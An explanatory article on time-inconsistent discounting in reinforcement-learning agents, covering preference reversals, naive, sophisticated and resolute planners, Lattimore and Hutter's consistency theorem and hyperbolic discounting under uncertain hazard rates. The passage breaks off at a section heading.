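# Time-inconsistent discounting in artificial agents with learned or designed utility functions

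## What does it mean to discount the future inconsistently?

An agent (a person, an animal or a machine that chooses among actions) discounts the future when it gives a reward less weight the later it arrives. It discounts inconsistently when it will later want to abandon the plan it prefers today, even though it has learned nothing new. Economists encountered this problem first. In 1937, Paul Samuelson set out what became their standard model of discounting. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, concluded that a person who is free to reconsider a spending plan will generally not keep following it.

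The same question arises for any machine that weighs rewards over time. In *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, Miller and Yampolskiy (2019) warned theorists of artificial general intelligence (AGI, a hypothetical machine with abilities as broad as a person's) that borrowing economists' standard model also means assuming, often without noticing, that a rational machine would keep to its plans.

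### Rewards, policies and discount functions

*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes an artificial agent in terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a machine learns from rewards. At each step the agent takes an action, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. The reward function is the rule that scores each step, and the policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action, given everything that has happened so far. In one example, a diner eats pizza or pasta every evening. The diner prefers pizza but dislikes eating the same meal two nights in a row, so the reward for tonight's pizza depends on last night's dinner.

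An agent needs a discount function as well as a reward function to determine how much of tonight's reward is worth giving up for tomorrow's. The discount function gives each reward a weight that depends on how far off the reward is. A utility function assigns each course of events a total utility, which is the sum of its rewards multiplied by their weights, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) writes the economists' model of a person in the same way, with well-being in each period in place of reward.

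Three discount functions recur in this literature. In each, t is the number of periods until the reward arrives.

- Exponential (or geometric) discounting: the weight is δ^t, with δ between 0 and 1.
- Hyperbolic discounting: the weight is 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k makes the curve steeper.
- Quasi-hyperbolic discounting: the weight is 1 for an immediate reward and β·δ^t for every later one, with β between 0 and 1 as an extra penalty on whatever is not immediate.

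With a period of one day and some arbitrary settings, the weights run as follows.

| Days until the reward | Exponential (δ = 0.9) | Hyperbolic (k = 1) | Quasi-hyperbolic (β = 0.5, δ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 30 | 0.042 | 0.032 | 0.021 |
| 60 | 0.0018 | 0.016 | 0.0009 |

For the exponential agent, a reward loses a tenth of its remaining weight with each day of delay. For the hyperbolic agent, it loses half its weight on the first day, a third of the remainder on the second, and less than 2% of the remainder on the sixtieth. The hyperbolic agent therefore seems much less patient over a day or a week, but it gives a reward two months away about nine times as much weight as the exponential agent does.

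### Sixteen on Tuesday or thirty on Wednesday

Miller and Yampolskiy illustrate the effect of this shape with an agent that weights a reward t days away by 1/(1 + t). On Monday, the agent knows that on Tuesday it will choose between getting 16 immediately and getting 30 on Wednesday. On Monday, the 16 is one day away and worth 16/2 = 8, while the 30 is two days away and worth 30/3 = 10, so the agent plans to wait for the 30. On Tuesday, the 16 is immediate and worth 16, while the 30 is one day away and worth 30/2 = 15, so the agent takes the 16. This switch from preferring the larger, later reward to preferring the smaller, sooner one as both get closer is called a preference reversal.

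The amounts and dates stayed the same, but the weight of Wednesday relative to Tuesday fell from two thirds on Monday to one half on Tuesday. With 30 available on Wednesday, the agent therefore plans on Monday to wait but changes its mind on Tuesday if the Tuesday reward is between 15 and 20. Below 15, it prefers to wait on both days, and above 20, it prefers the Tuesday reward on both days.

An exponential discounter has no such window. On Monday it prefers a reward X on Tuesday to a reward Y on Wednesday if δX is greater than δ²Y. Divide both sides by δ and the condition becomes X greater than δY, which is exactly the test it will apply on Tuesday. With δ = 0.9 the agent compares 14.4 with 24.3 on Monday and 16 with 27 on Tuesday, and waits. With δ = 0.5 it compares 8 with 7.5 and then 16 with 15, and takes the 16 as it always intended. (Strotz proved that no other curve has this property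 if the agent applies it afresh from each new present.)

The quasi-hyperbolic agent in the table does reverse its preference. On Monday it values the sooner reward at 7.2 and the later one at 12.15, but on Tuesday it values them at 16 and 13.5. The switch happens all at once, when the sooner reward becomes immediate, because the agent discounts by a constant factor of δ per day between any two future dates, whereas the hyperbolic agent's trade-off shifts a little every day.

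In sliding discounting, the agent recounts the delay every day, so Wednesday has a weight of one third on Monday and one half on Tuesday. In fixed-date discounting, it gives each date a weight once and keeps it. Had the agent kept Monday's weights, it would still have valued the 30 at 10 and the 16 at 8, and it would have waited for the 30 even with a hyperbolic discount curve. Strotz illustrated the difference with a glass of champagne on 26 September. The weight stays the same as the day approaches if he cares about the date because it is his birthday, but it will probably rise if he cares because the date is a certain number of weeks away. He thought this dependence on distance was crucial to the whole problem.

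### Impatience, news and chance

An agent can be impatient without being inconsistent. An exponential agent with δ = 0.1 is very impatient, preferring 16 on Tuesday to 150 on Wednesday, but it has the same preference on both Monday and Tuesday. A hyperbolic agent with k = 0.01 is patient, since a day's wait reduces a reward's weight by only about 1%, but it is inconsistent. If the alternative is 30 on Wednesday, a Tuesday reward between roughly 29.703 and 29.706 would make it prefer the Wednesday reward on Monday and then switch to the Tuesday reward on Tuesday. Strotz similarly remarked that a person who keeps breaking plans may still spend more cautiously than a consistent planner who discounts more steeply.

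A change of plan in response to new information does not count as inconsistent discounting either. If the agent hears on Tuesday that whoever owes it the 30 is going bankrupt, it should take the 16. Strotz asked his question about a person whose original expectations all come true, and the psychiatrist George Ainslie likewise defines impulsiveness as a temporary preference for the poorer option without any new information about its value.

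Chance is harder to rule out as the cause of a switch. An agent that tosses a coin on both days will sometimes plan to wait and then not wait, and it will switch the other way just as often. But chance can also make a consistent agent switch mostly towards the immediate option, as *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* (Strack and Taubinsky, 2021) shows. The paper's example is based on a well-known experiment in which about half the participants chose a healthy snack a week ahead and only about a fifth chose one on the day. Suppose that on the day a person has a 20% chance of feeling overfull, in which case the healthy snack is better by 5 units of utility. Otherwise the unhealthy snack is better by 1. A week ahead, the healthy snack is better on average, by 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2, so everyone in this position orders it. On the day, four in five want to switch. They are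 still consistent, because they ordered the snack that was better on average and changed their choice only after learning how full they felt.

Strack and Taubinsky prove that, for a wide class of preferences and with the earlier ranking fully observed, an observer can rule out a consistent agent of this kind only if the agent prefers one option beforehand and then prefers the other in every state it might find itself in. Otherwise, the observer has to assume something about what the agent learned between the two dates, and the conclusion depends heavily on that assumption. In their example about dividing effort between two periods, a single set of choices fits values of β from 0.15 (an extreme bias towards the present) to 8.17 (an extreme bias towards the future).

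### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

In many experiments, the researcher asks subjects on a single day about rewards at several delays and fits a curve to the answers, without checking whether their choices change as time passes. Frederick and colleagues point out that the classic reports of preference reversal are of this type. Subjects preferred $100 now to $110 tomorrow and, in the same session, $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. Researchers implicitly assumed that the same people would reverse their later-dated choice if asked again a month later.

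Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates three properties that this belief runs together.

An agent's rankings on a given day are stationary if its choice between two dated rewards depends only on their sizes and the time between them, not on how far off they are. The agent with weights 1/(1 + t) violates stationarity in its Monday rankings alone. On Monday, it prefers 16 that day to 30 on Tuesday, but it also prefers 30 on Wednesday to 16 on Tuesday.

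Time invariance holds if the agent applies the same rule at every date. For example, it weighs "now" against "tomorrow" the same way on Tuesday as it did on Monday. Sliding discounting with an unchanging curve satisfies this condition.

An agent's preferences are time-consistent if it ranks the same dated rewards, such as 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday, the same way on Monday as on Tuesday.

Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. Suppose a stationary, time-invariant agent prefers, on Monday, 30 on Wednesday to 16 on Tuesday. By invariance, the same preference holds a day later, so on Tuesday it prefers 30 on Thursday to 16 on Wednesday. By stationarity, moving both rewards a day closer doesn't change its preference, so on Tuesday it also prefers 30 on Wednesday to 16 on Tuesday. This matches its preference on Monday, as consistency requires. The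 other two proofs are similar.

A hyperbolic curve measured on one day therefore shows a failure of stationarity, but predicting a reversal also requires time invariance. The fixed-date agent has such a curve and never changes its plan. Frederick and colleagues note that an agent can also discount exponentially on every day and still be inconsistent if the rate changes between days. If δ is 0.9 on Monday and 0.5 on Tuesday, the agent plans on Monday to wait for the 30 (24.3 against 14.4) but takes the 16 on Tuesday (16 against 15). A researcher who tested it on only one of those days would see no sign of inconsistency.

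Some people give non-stationary answers but are consistent over time, while others give stationary answers and later change their minds. Halevy asked students at the University of British Columbia to choose between $100 immediately and some other sum a week later, and between $100 in four weeks and some other sum in five. Four weeks later, he offered them the second choice again, with the $100 now immediate. Of the 117 students in the main analysis, 51 gave non-stationary answers on the first day, but 15 of those were consistent. The other 66 gave stationary answers, and 25 of them changed their minds. Judging consistency from the first day's answers alone would therefore have misclassified 40 of the 117 students, about a third (38 if differences of a dollar are ignored). Halevy suggests one reason a consistent person can look hyperbolic. A student who doubts that the experimenter will return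 with the money has a reason to take an immediate payment, but that doubt applies about equally to payments in week four and week five.

In *Time consistency and stationarity*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that time invariance is a stronger assumption than it looks. Suppose someone enjoys wine now and then but not two days in a row. She had none yesterday and wants a glass today. She also knows that she will drink on day nine, so she prefers none on day ten. Her preferences violate stationarity, and when day ten arrives they also violate Halevy's invariance, even though her tastes never changed and her preference about day ten stayed the same. Schwarz concludes that a preference for "wine on day ten" means little unless one specifies what happens on the days around it. The objection seems right, but it matters less for an artificial agent in Lattimore and Hutter's framework, where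 the taste for variety is part of the reward function (as with the pizza and pasta) and the agent compares whole courses of events.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

Two agents with the same discount function can behave differently, depending on how they expect to act later. Suppose we add an option to Miller and Yampolskiy's example that lets the agent take 9 on Monday and give up everything later. On Monday, the agent values the 9 at 9, the 16 on Tuesday at 8, and the 30 on Wednesday at 10.

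A naive agent plans as if its later selves will follow its present plan. It turns down the 9 because it expects to collect the 30, but on Tuesday it takes the 16, which is the worst of the three outcomes by the weights it had on Monday. Miller and Yampolskiy give the example of a person who plays video games today, sincerely intending to clean the room tomorrow, and does the same the next day.

A sophisticated agent foresees what its later selves will choose and plans around them. On Monday it knows that it would take the 16 on Tuesday rather than wait for the 30, so it compares the 9 with the 16, which is worth 8 to it on Monday, and takes the 9. Strotz called this the strategy of consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan among those one will actually follow. He thought that such a person would rather bind the later self if there were a way. In this example, the agent would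 give up as much as 1 on Monday for a lock that forced it to wait until Wednesday. In the example of the untidy room, the sophisticated person cleans half of it today, or promises a roommate $1,000 if it is still dirty tomorrow night.

A resolute agent carries out its first plan even when it would now prefer another. It declines the 9, turns down the 16 on Tuesday although it would then rather take it, and collects 30 on Wednesday. By Monday's weights it does best of the three. Strotz would not have called it rational, since he held that an old plan gives no reason to act once it is no longer the best one. By Tuesday's weights, taking the 16 is better, and it is hard to see what in the example could decide which day's weights to use.

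### Where an artificial utility function might come from

Miller and Yampolskiy name three possible origins for the utility function of an AGI. Programmers might choose it deliberately, and Miller and Yampolskiy urge them to pick one with time-consistent preferences, which would somewhat simplify aligning the machine's values with human needs. The function might instead emerge unpredictably from the machine's code. In that case, the two claim, it will "almost certainly" be time-inconsistent, because most ways of discounting the future are. Or it might come from human brains, as some combination of human preferences. Since many of those preferences are time-inconsistent, the machine's could be as well.

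## Which discounting rules keep a designed agent to its plans?

Exponential discounting is the usual answer for a programmer who follows Miller and Yampolskiy's advice and wants a machine that keeps to its plans. Strotz found that it is the only rule that works for an agent that applies the same discount curve afresh from each new present. *General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) identifies a much larger family of rules that work when the weights can depend on the agent's age.

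### A list of weights for each age

In Samuelson's model, the agent has a single list of weights, one for each length of delay. Lattimore and Hutter give the agent a new list at every step. The list for step k contains a weight for each date from k onwards, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total of weighted rewards. The lists need not resemble each other, so an agent could care only about the next week when it is new and about the next century when it is old, much as children plan a few months ahead and adults think about retirement.

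The agent is time-consistent if, in every possible environment, the policies that are best by one step's list are also best for the remaining choices by any other step's list. If the agent would change its plan in even one possible environment, its lists are inconsistent, whether or not it ever encounters that environment.

Lattimore and Hutter's main theorem is that the lists are consistent exactly when each later list is a rescaling of the first one over the dates that remain. If d(k, t) is the weight that the agent gives at step k to a reward at date t, there must be a positive number α(k) for each step such that

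d(k, t) = α(k) · d(1, t) for every date t from k onwards.

The table applies this test to the agent from the previous section, which on Monday weights a reward t days away by 1/(1 + t).

| Reward arrives on | Weight on Monday | Weight on Tuesday (sliding) | Weight on Tuesday (fixed-date) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Wednesday | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Thursday | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

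With sliding discounting, the weight of Tuesday's reward doubles from Monday to Tuesday, while the weight of Wednesday's rises by a half and Thursday's by a third. The agent is inconsistent because no single multiplier converts the weights used on Monday into those used on Tuesday. With fixed-date discounting, the weights don't change overnight, so the multiplier is 1 for every date and the agent is consistent.

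One direction of the proof is short. If the agent multiplies all its weights by the same positive number, every policy's total is multiplied by that number too, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

To prove the converse, Lattimore and Hutter build an environment with a single choice, between a reward of r at one date and a reward of 1 at a later date. The agent prefers the sooner reward if r is greater than the later date's weight divided by the sooner date's weight. If some later list of weights is not a rescaling of the first, this ratio differs between the two lists for at least one pair of dates. If r is halfway between the two ratios, the agent prefers the sooner reward under one list and the later reward under the other.

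For the sliding agent in the table, the two ratios are 2/3 and 1/2, so the halfway point is 7/12. If the later reward is 30, the sooner reward at that point is 17.5, the middle of the range from 15 to 20 in which this agent reverses its choice.

A consistent agent can never start caring about a date that it used to ignore. Suppose an agent gives a date zero weight at first and positive weight later. It goes from being indifferent between a reward on that date and no reward to strictly preferring the reward, so its set of best policies changes.

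### Why sliding rules have to be exponential

Strotz's result follows from the theorem. Let w(n) be the weight of a reward n steps away, with w(0) = 1. In sliding discounting, a reward that is n + 1 steps away today will be n steps away tomorrow, so its weight changes from w(n + 1) to w(n). Consistency requires the weights for all dates to change by the same factor α, so w(n) = α · w(n + 1) for all n. The weights are therefore 1, 1/α, 1/α², and so on. This is exponential discounting with δ = 1/α, or no discounting if α is 1.

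Strotz reached the same result differently, by considering a consumer with a fixed stock to spend over a continuous period. The best plan spreads the spending so that a little extra is worth the same, after discounting, at every moment. That plan remains the best one at later dates only if the discount function falls at a constant percentage rate.

Strotz also noted that in more complicated problems each later discount function must be a positive multiple of the earlier one, which is essentially the condition in the 2013 theorem. But he assumed that the weights depend only on how far off a date is, and under that assumption only exponential discounting meets the condition.

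Even an exponential agent is inconsistent if its discount factor changes from one day to the next, as in the earlier example of a switch from 0.9 to 0.5. Such an agent pursues a different objective at each step, so *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* treats its planning as a game against its own later selves.

The discount factor can vary without making the agent inconsistent if it is tied to calendar dates. Suppose a reward loses 10% of its weight between Monday and Tuesday and 50% between Tuesday and Wednesday, whatever day the agent does the calculation. On Monday, the agent weights rewards on the three days at 1, 0.9 and 0.45. On Tuesday, it weights rewards on the remaining two days at 1 and 0.5. These are Monday's weights divided by 0.9, so the agent is consistent.

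### Any curve will do if the dates are fixed

Under the theorem, a programmer can choose any initial weights for future dates, and the agent will be consistent if it keeps each date's weight unchanged as time passes. Lattimore and Hutter point out that every consistent rule is of this kind, apart from irrelevant rescaling. Even hyperbolic discounting is consistent if the agent always measures delay from the day it started running.

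One example is power discounting, which gives a reward at step t a weight of 1/t^β, with β greater than 1. If β = 2, an agent at step 1 gives a reward one step away a quarter of the weight of an immediate one. At step 10, waiting one step reduces a reward's weight by about 17%, and at step 100 by about 2%. The agent becomes more patient as it ages, but it never changes its plan, because at step 1 it already trades off step 100 against step 101 at the rate it will use at step 100.

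Lattimore and Hutter have a practical reason for wanting such an agent. If a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown odds discounts exponentially, further experimenting eventually stops being worthwhile, because the benefit of knowing more would arrive too late to matter much. The gambler may then stick with an inferior machine for ever. Under certain conditions, an agent with a more farsighted discount function keeps learning enough for its average loss per step to shrink towards zero.

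Power discounting needs a reliable clock. If an operator restarts the agent at step 100 and its clock goes back to 1, a reward one step away will again have only a quarter of the weight of an immediate one, and the agent may abandon plans it made before the restart. An exponential agent would keep its plans, because the restart multiplies all its weights by the same factor. This is a reason to prefer exponential discounting in a machine that people will copy, pause or reset. Lattimore and Hutter also mention that its mathematics is simple and that the discount factor can be interpreted as a constant chance, at each step, that the agent will survive to the next.

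An agent that doesn't discount at all, giving every date a weight of 1, is also consistent. Any reason to prefer early rewards can go into the description of the environment. But the agent's total reward can be infinite, in which case it may have no best policy. Lattimore and Hutter therefore allow this rule only in environments where the rewards still to come eventually dwindle to nothing, whatever the agent does.

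### An agent that looks two steps ahead

To keep the calculation manageable, programmers often limit how far ahead an agent looks. Lattimore and Hutter show how badly this can go wrong with an example in which the agent can stop at any step and receives a reward of t/(t + 1) for stopping at step t. The reward is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2 and 3/4 at step 3. Until it stops, the agent gets nothing.

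Suppose the agent counts rewards at the present step and the next one in full and ignores all later rewards. At step 1, it can have 1/2 immediately or 2/3 at the next step, so it continues, intending to stop at step 2. At step 2, it can have 2/3 immediately or 3/4 at the next step, so it continues again. At every step it prefers to stop at the next one, so it never stops and never earns anything. In the theorem's terms, the weights used at step 2 are not a rescaling of those used at step 1, because step 3 has a weight of zero at step 1 and a weight of one at step 2.

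A longer horizon would not help. An agent that considers a hundred steps, including the present one, plans at step 1 to stop at step 100 and at step 2 to stop at step 101, so it also never stops and earns nothing. An agent that considers only the present step takes the reward of 1/2 immediately.

An exponential agent with δ = 0.9 has no such trouble. Here are its values for stopping at each of the first four steps.

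| Stop at step | Payment | Weight (0.9^t) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.900 | 0.450 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.810 | 0.540 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.729 | 0.547 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.656 | 0.525 |

The agent plans to stop at step 3. When it recalculates at step 2, each delay is one step shorter, which raises all the remaining values by the same factor, so step 3 is still the best. It stops there and collects 0.75.

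An agent with a fixed lifetime is also consistent. It counts every reward up to a certain date in full and ignores everything later. If that date is step 10, the agent plans from the beginning to stop there and collects 10/11. At step 9 it considers the present step and the next, as the two-step agent does, but at step 10 it considers only the present step, because its final date stays fixed while the two-step agent's horizon keeps moving forward. However, the programmer has to know in advance how long the agent will run. The agent is also indifferent to anything after its final date, which could be dangerous if it is still running then.

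### Why moving horizons seldom do harm

Moving horizons are nevertheless very common. A chess program with a fixed search depth might look eight moves ahead, assuming both sides play as well as possible, then make one move and look eight moves ahead from the new position. Engineers use a similar method, model predictive control, to run chemical plants and other systems. The controller calculates the best settings for a fixed period ahead, applies the first of them, and repeats the calculation with the period shifted forward by one step.

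Lattimore and Hutter remark that serious inconsistency seems rare among game-playing programs, presumably because most games don't have a reward structure like the one in their example, where waiting carries no penalty and always brings a slightly better reward within reach. If each step of waiting instead reduces the reward by 0.1, the two-step agent compares 0.5 with 0.667 − 0.1 = 0.567 at step 1 and continues. At step 2, it compares 0.667 with 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65 and stops. Stopping at step 2 is the best possible plan without discounting, since stopping at step 3 would yield only 0.55 after two steps of waiting.

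A factory controller is usually in this second position, because it is penalized for as long as the temperature or pressure is off target. Many designers also add an estimate of how good the situation will be at the end of the window. A chess program, for instance, scores the positions it reaches at its maximum depth. The score is a rough estimate meant to reflect the rest of the game, so what might happen beyond the program's horizon still affects its choice of move.

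### How much harm can a small inconsistency do?

Computers round numbers, so even an agent with exponential discounting may have lists of discount weights that are not exact rescalings of one another. Lattimore and Hutter prove that small errors of this kind reduce the value of the agent's behavior only slightly, at least as measured by its original weights.

They measure the damage as regret. Take the value of the best plan at step 1, and subtract the value of what a naive agent actually does when it follows whichever plan looks best at each step. Both values use the weights from step 1. (By the weights of a later step, the change of plan may look like an improvement.) Next, define the gap between two successive lists as the sum of the differences between their weights, taken without regard to sign, over the dates that both lists cover. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, then

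regret ≤ ε + gap(1, 2) + gap(2, 3) + … + gap(T − 1, T).

Here ε is any small amount, and T is the first step from which the agent could collect at most ε more, measured with its step-1 weights. If the lists barely change from one step to the next, the gaps are small and so is the regret.

On any given date, the rewards from two plans differ by at most 1, so changing that date's weight by 0.01 shifts the comparison between the plans by at most 0.01. Summed over all dates, the loss from one change of list is at most the gap between the lists. Adding up these gaps over all steps gives the bound.

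The bound depends on the gaps between lists, which change with how the lists are scaled. Suppose a programmer writes exponential weights as δ to the power of the delay, so that the present always has a weight of 1. The gap between each list and the next is then 1, although the agent is perfectly consistent. If the programmer instead writes the weights as δ to the power of the date, every gap is zero. Rescaling a list doesn't affect behaviour, so it makes sense to scale the lists to match as closely as possible before calculating the bound.

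The bound also helps explain when a moving horizon is safe. Suppose an agent has exponential weights with δ = 0.9 but can only look ahead over a window of N steps. At each step one new date enters this window, and the gap is the weight of that date. The regret is at most roughly the combined weight of the N dates after the first window. If the first step has a weight of 1, this comes to a little over 2 for N = 10, a large part of the maximum of 6.5 that the agent could earn within its window. For N = 50 it is about 0.05, out of a maximum of about 9.9.

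Many agents will do better than the bound. In the stopping problem, consider an agent that discounts by 0.9 but looks only at the present step and the next. It continues at step 1, where it compares 0.5 for stopping with 0.6 for waiting, and at step 2, where it compares 0.667 with 0.675. At step 3 it compares 0.75 with 0.72 and stops, as the exponential agent with an unlimited horizon does. The original two-step agent did badly because each new date entered its horizon with full weight, which made every gap equal to 1.

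In some cases the regret is almost as large as the bound, so the bound can't be improved in general. Lattimore and Hutter construct an agent that gives no weight to the present step and full weight to almost all the later ones. It could have a steady stream of rewards close to 1, but it keeps postponing the start to get a slightly better stream, and so ends up with nothing as measured by its first list of weights.

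### A procrastinating agent in simulation

Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIµ Implementation*, tested several discounting rules in a simulated agent that approximated AIµ, a version of Hutter's AIXI. AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent in an unknown environment, whereas AIµ knows its environment from the start. They chose AIµ so that any change of plan would come from the discounting and not from learning.

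The environment offered two actions. One gave a reward of 4 every time, and the other gave nothing for five steps and then 1,000 on the sixth if the agent did not switch in between. To choose an action, the agent sampled thousands of possible futures up to ten steps ahead (seven in the test of power discounting). The researchers recorded its plan at each of 200 steps and counted an action as inconsistent if it differed from what the agent had planned one step earlier. They acknowledge that this count can miss departures from older plans.

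For hyperbolic discounting, they tried values of k from 1.0 to 3.0 in steps of 0.2. Below 1.8, the agent went for the 1,000 again and again and collected 33,000 in total. Above 1.8, it took the 4 every time and ended up with 792. At exactly 1.8, the agent planned at every step to take the 4 once more and then begin the six steps towards the 1,000. It never began. All 200 of its actions counted as inconsistent, and it earned the same 792 as the agents that had never planned to do anything else. (The longer version of the paper gives the directions above and below 1.8 the wrong way round, but the published summary by Lamont and colleagues has them right.)

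All eleven of these hyperbolic rules are inconsistent by the theorem, but ten produced no inconsistent action by this count. Both results can hold because the theorem only guarantees that some environment will make the agent change its plan. An agent can discount hyperbolically and still keep to its plans when it faces a single pair of rewards and a fixed delay.

It is less clear why the procrastination appeared at k = 1.8. Under the published formula and rewards, with an immediate reward counted in full, starting at once would be worth 1,000/(1 + 5 × 1.8) = 100. Taking the reward of 4 first would be worth 4 + 1,000/(1 + 6 × 1.8), or about 88.7. An agent that calculated exactly would therefore start at once, and would procrastinate only if k were about 8 or higher.

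The results for exponential discounting suggest that the sampling made the agent too short-sighted. By Lamont and colleagues' count it never acted inconsistently, but with δ = 0.4 it took the 4 every time, even though by exact calculation the 1,000 was worth 10.24 at the outset and an endless series of 4s only 6.67. At δ = 0.5 the agent switched erratically between the two courses, which they attribute to inaccuracy in the search. The experiment shows an artificial agent procrastinating indefinitely, but the value of k at which this happened probably reflects the planning method as well as the discount function.

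The same doubt applies to Lamont and colleagues' test of power discounting, with β = 1.01. For about 100 steps, the agent took the reward of 4. It then began to pursue the reward of 1,000, at first occasionally and then more and more often, until it did nothing else. It collected 15,412 in total and took no inconsistent actions. Lamont and colleagues attribute the change to the agent's growing patience. Yet at step 1, the power discount weights are almost identical to hyperbolic weights with k = 1, and the hyperbolic agent with k = 1 pursued the 1,000 from the beginning. The two runs used different search settings, which may explain the slow start better than the weights do.

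## Does an agent built to discount hyperbolically change its mind?

By Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, a hyperbolic agent is time-consistent if it keeps the weight it first gave to each date, and inconsistent if it restarts its discount curve from the current time at each step. Which it should do depends on why its designer wanted a hyperbolic curve.

*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) gives several reasons for abandoning exponential discounting. A single exponential factor makes an agent neglect everything beyond a certain horizon, and experiments suggest that people, pigeons and rats discount hyperbolically. The paper's main argument is about danger and comes from Sozou's *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (1998).

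### Danger at an unknown rate

Suppose a reward may vanish before the agent can collect it. If the hazard rate is known and constant at λ per period, the reward is still there after t periods with probability e^(−λt). An agent that maximizes expected reward should weight the reward by this probability, which is exponential discounting with a discount factor of δ = e^(−λ) per period.

Sozou considered a rate that is constant but unknown. The agent should then average the survival probability over all the rates it thinks possible. Suppose its beliefs about the rate follow the exponential density (1/k)·e^(−λ/k), which makes low rates more likely than high ones and has a mean of k. Integrating over all λ from 0 upwards gives

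∫ (1/k)·e^(−λ/k) · e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt).

This is the hyperbolic weight, and k is the hazard rate the agent expects on average. The curve flattens because a reward that has lasted a long time probably has a low hazard rate. With k = 1 per day, the agent gives the reward a 50% chance of lasting the first day. If it lasts nine days, its chance of lasting through the tenth day is 10/11, or 91%.

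The curve depends on what the agent believes about the rate. If it thinks every rate from 0 to k is equally likely, for example, the weight is (1 − e^(−kt))/(kt).

### What the agent learns by surviving

Sozou's formula gives the weights at the moment when the agent first considers the reward. If nothing has gone wrong after m periods, the agent has evidence that the danger is low. Bayes's rule multiplies its original density by e^(−λm), the probability of surviving that long at each rate. The result is another exponential density, with a mean of k/(1 + km) instead of k. The weight of a reward t periods further on is therefore

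1 / (1 + kt/(1 + km)) = (1 + km) / (1 + k(m + t)).

The numerator is the same for every future date, so the new weights are the old ones rescaled and the agent is consistent. It uses fixed-date discounting, with each date's weight set at the start.

In Miller and Yampolskiy's example, k is 1, and on Monday the agent plans to wait for a reward of 30 on Wednesday rather than take 16 on Tuesday. If it is still alive on Tuesday, its expected hazard rate has fallen to 1/2, so it gives Wednesday's reward a weight of 2/3. The 30 is then worth 20, more than the 16, so the agent still waits. It would take the 16 only if it reset k to 1, ignoring what it learned from surviving Monday.

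Fedus and colleagues use Sozou's argument to explain why people who would take a smaller sum today over a larger one tomorrow will wait the extra day if both sums are a year away. A promise that has held for 365 days will probably hold for one more. But this is an equally good reason to wait once day 365 arrives.

The same consistency holds for any beliefs about survival, not only the exponential density. Let S(t) be the agent's initial probability of surviving for t periods. Once it has survived m periods, its probability of surviving t more is S(m + t)/S(m). Dividing by S(m), which is the same for every future date, leaves the relative weights of those dates unchanged. So an agent that discounts only because of a danger to its own survival, and that updates correctly, never reverses its preferences merely because time has passed.

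Restarting the curve would not be justified even if the danger changed every day and past survival were no guide to it. If each day's rate is a fresh draw from Sozou's density, the chance of surviving any one day is 1/(1 + k), and the chance of surviving t days is that number to the power t, which is exponential discounting.

Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, raise a similar objection to Sozou's model as an explanation of human behaviour. They argue that the model cannot explain why people start saving for Christmas in January and then spend the money in the summer, and that it even predicts the opposite change, towards more patience.

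Whether the agent changes its mind depends on what is at risk. If the agent itself may die, both rewards are subject to the same risk and its preference does not change. If each reward is separately at risk, at the same unknown rate, the survival of both is stronger evidence of safety than the survival of one. In the running example, the agent would then give Wednesday's reward a weight of 3/4 on Tuesday and turn down anything under 22.5, although on Monday it would have planned to accept anything over 20. It changes its preference because it has learned that both rewards survived, so this is not inconsistent discounting.

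Dasgupta and Maskin's own explanation is uncertainty about when a reward will arrive. They imagine a blackbird choosing between raspberries and more nourishing blackberries that ripen later. Suppose, for illustration, that the raspberries are worth 10 and due in four days, and the blackberries are worth 12 and due in eight. Either may ripen early, with the probability spread evenly at 10 percentage points per day before the due date, for a total of 40% for the raspberries and 80% for the blackberries. Crows may also eat the fruit, at a hazard rate of 0.1 per day. At the outset the blackberries are worth about 7.7 and the raspberries 7.3. If neither has ripened as the fourth day ends, the raspberries are worth 10 and the blackberries only 9.3, because much of their chance of ripening early has gone. The bird switches to the sooner reward, as a hyperbolic discounter would, but it is consistent,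 because it could have planned from the start to switch if the fruit was still unripe on day four.

### Learning many horizons at once

Many reinforcement learners estimate a Q-value for each action, which is the total discounted reward the agent can expect after taking it. With exponential discounting, the agent can use the Bellman equation, which sets the value of an action equal to its immediate reward plus δ times the value of the situation that follows. The agent can therefore improve each estimate using its estimate for the next situation. This works because exponential discounting, unlike hyperbolic discounting, keeps the relative weights of future rewards the same one step later.

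Fedus and colleagues get round this by building the hyperbolic curve out of exponential ones:

∫ δ^(kt) dδ = 1/(1 + kt), with δ running from 0 to 1.

For k = 1, the hyperbolic weight of a reward two steps away is 1/3, which is the average of δ² over all discount factors δ between 0 and 1. The same averaging works for Q-values, as long as they are all for the same policy.

An agent cannot learn infinitely many Q-values, so Fedus and colleagues choose a limited number of discount factors, most of them close to 1. A single neural network processes the situation, and a separate output layer for each factor estimates the exponential Q-values in the usual way. The agent adds these estimates, weighted to approximate the integral, and takes the action with the highest total.

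### Pathworld and the Atari games

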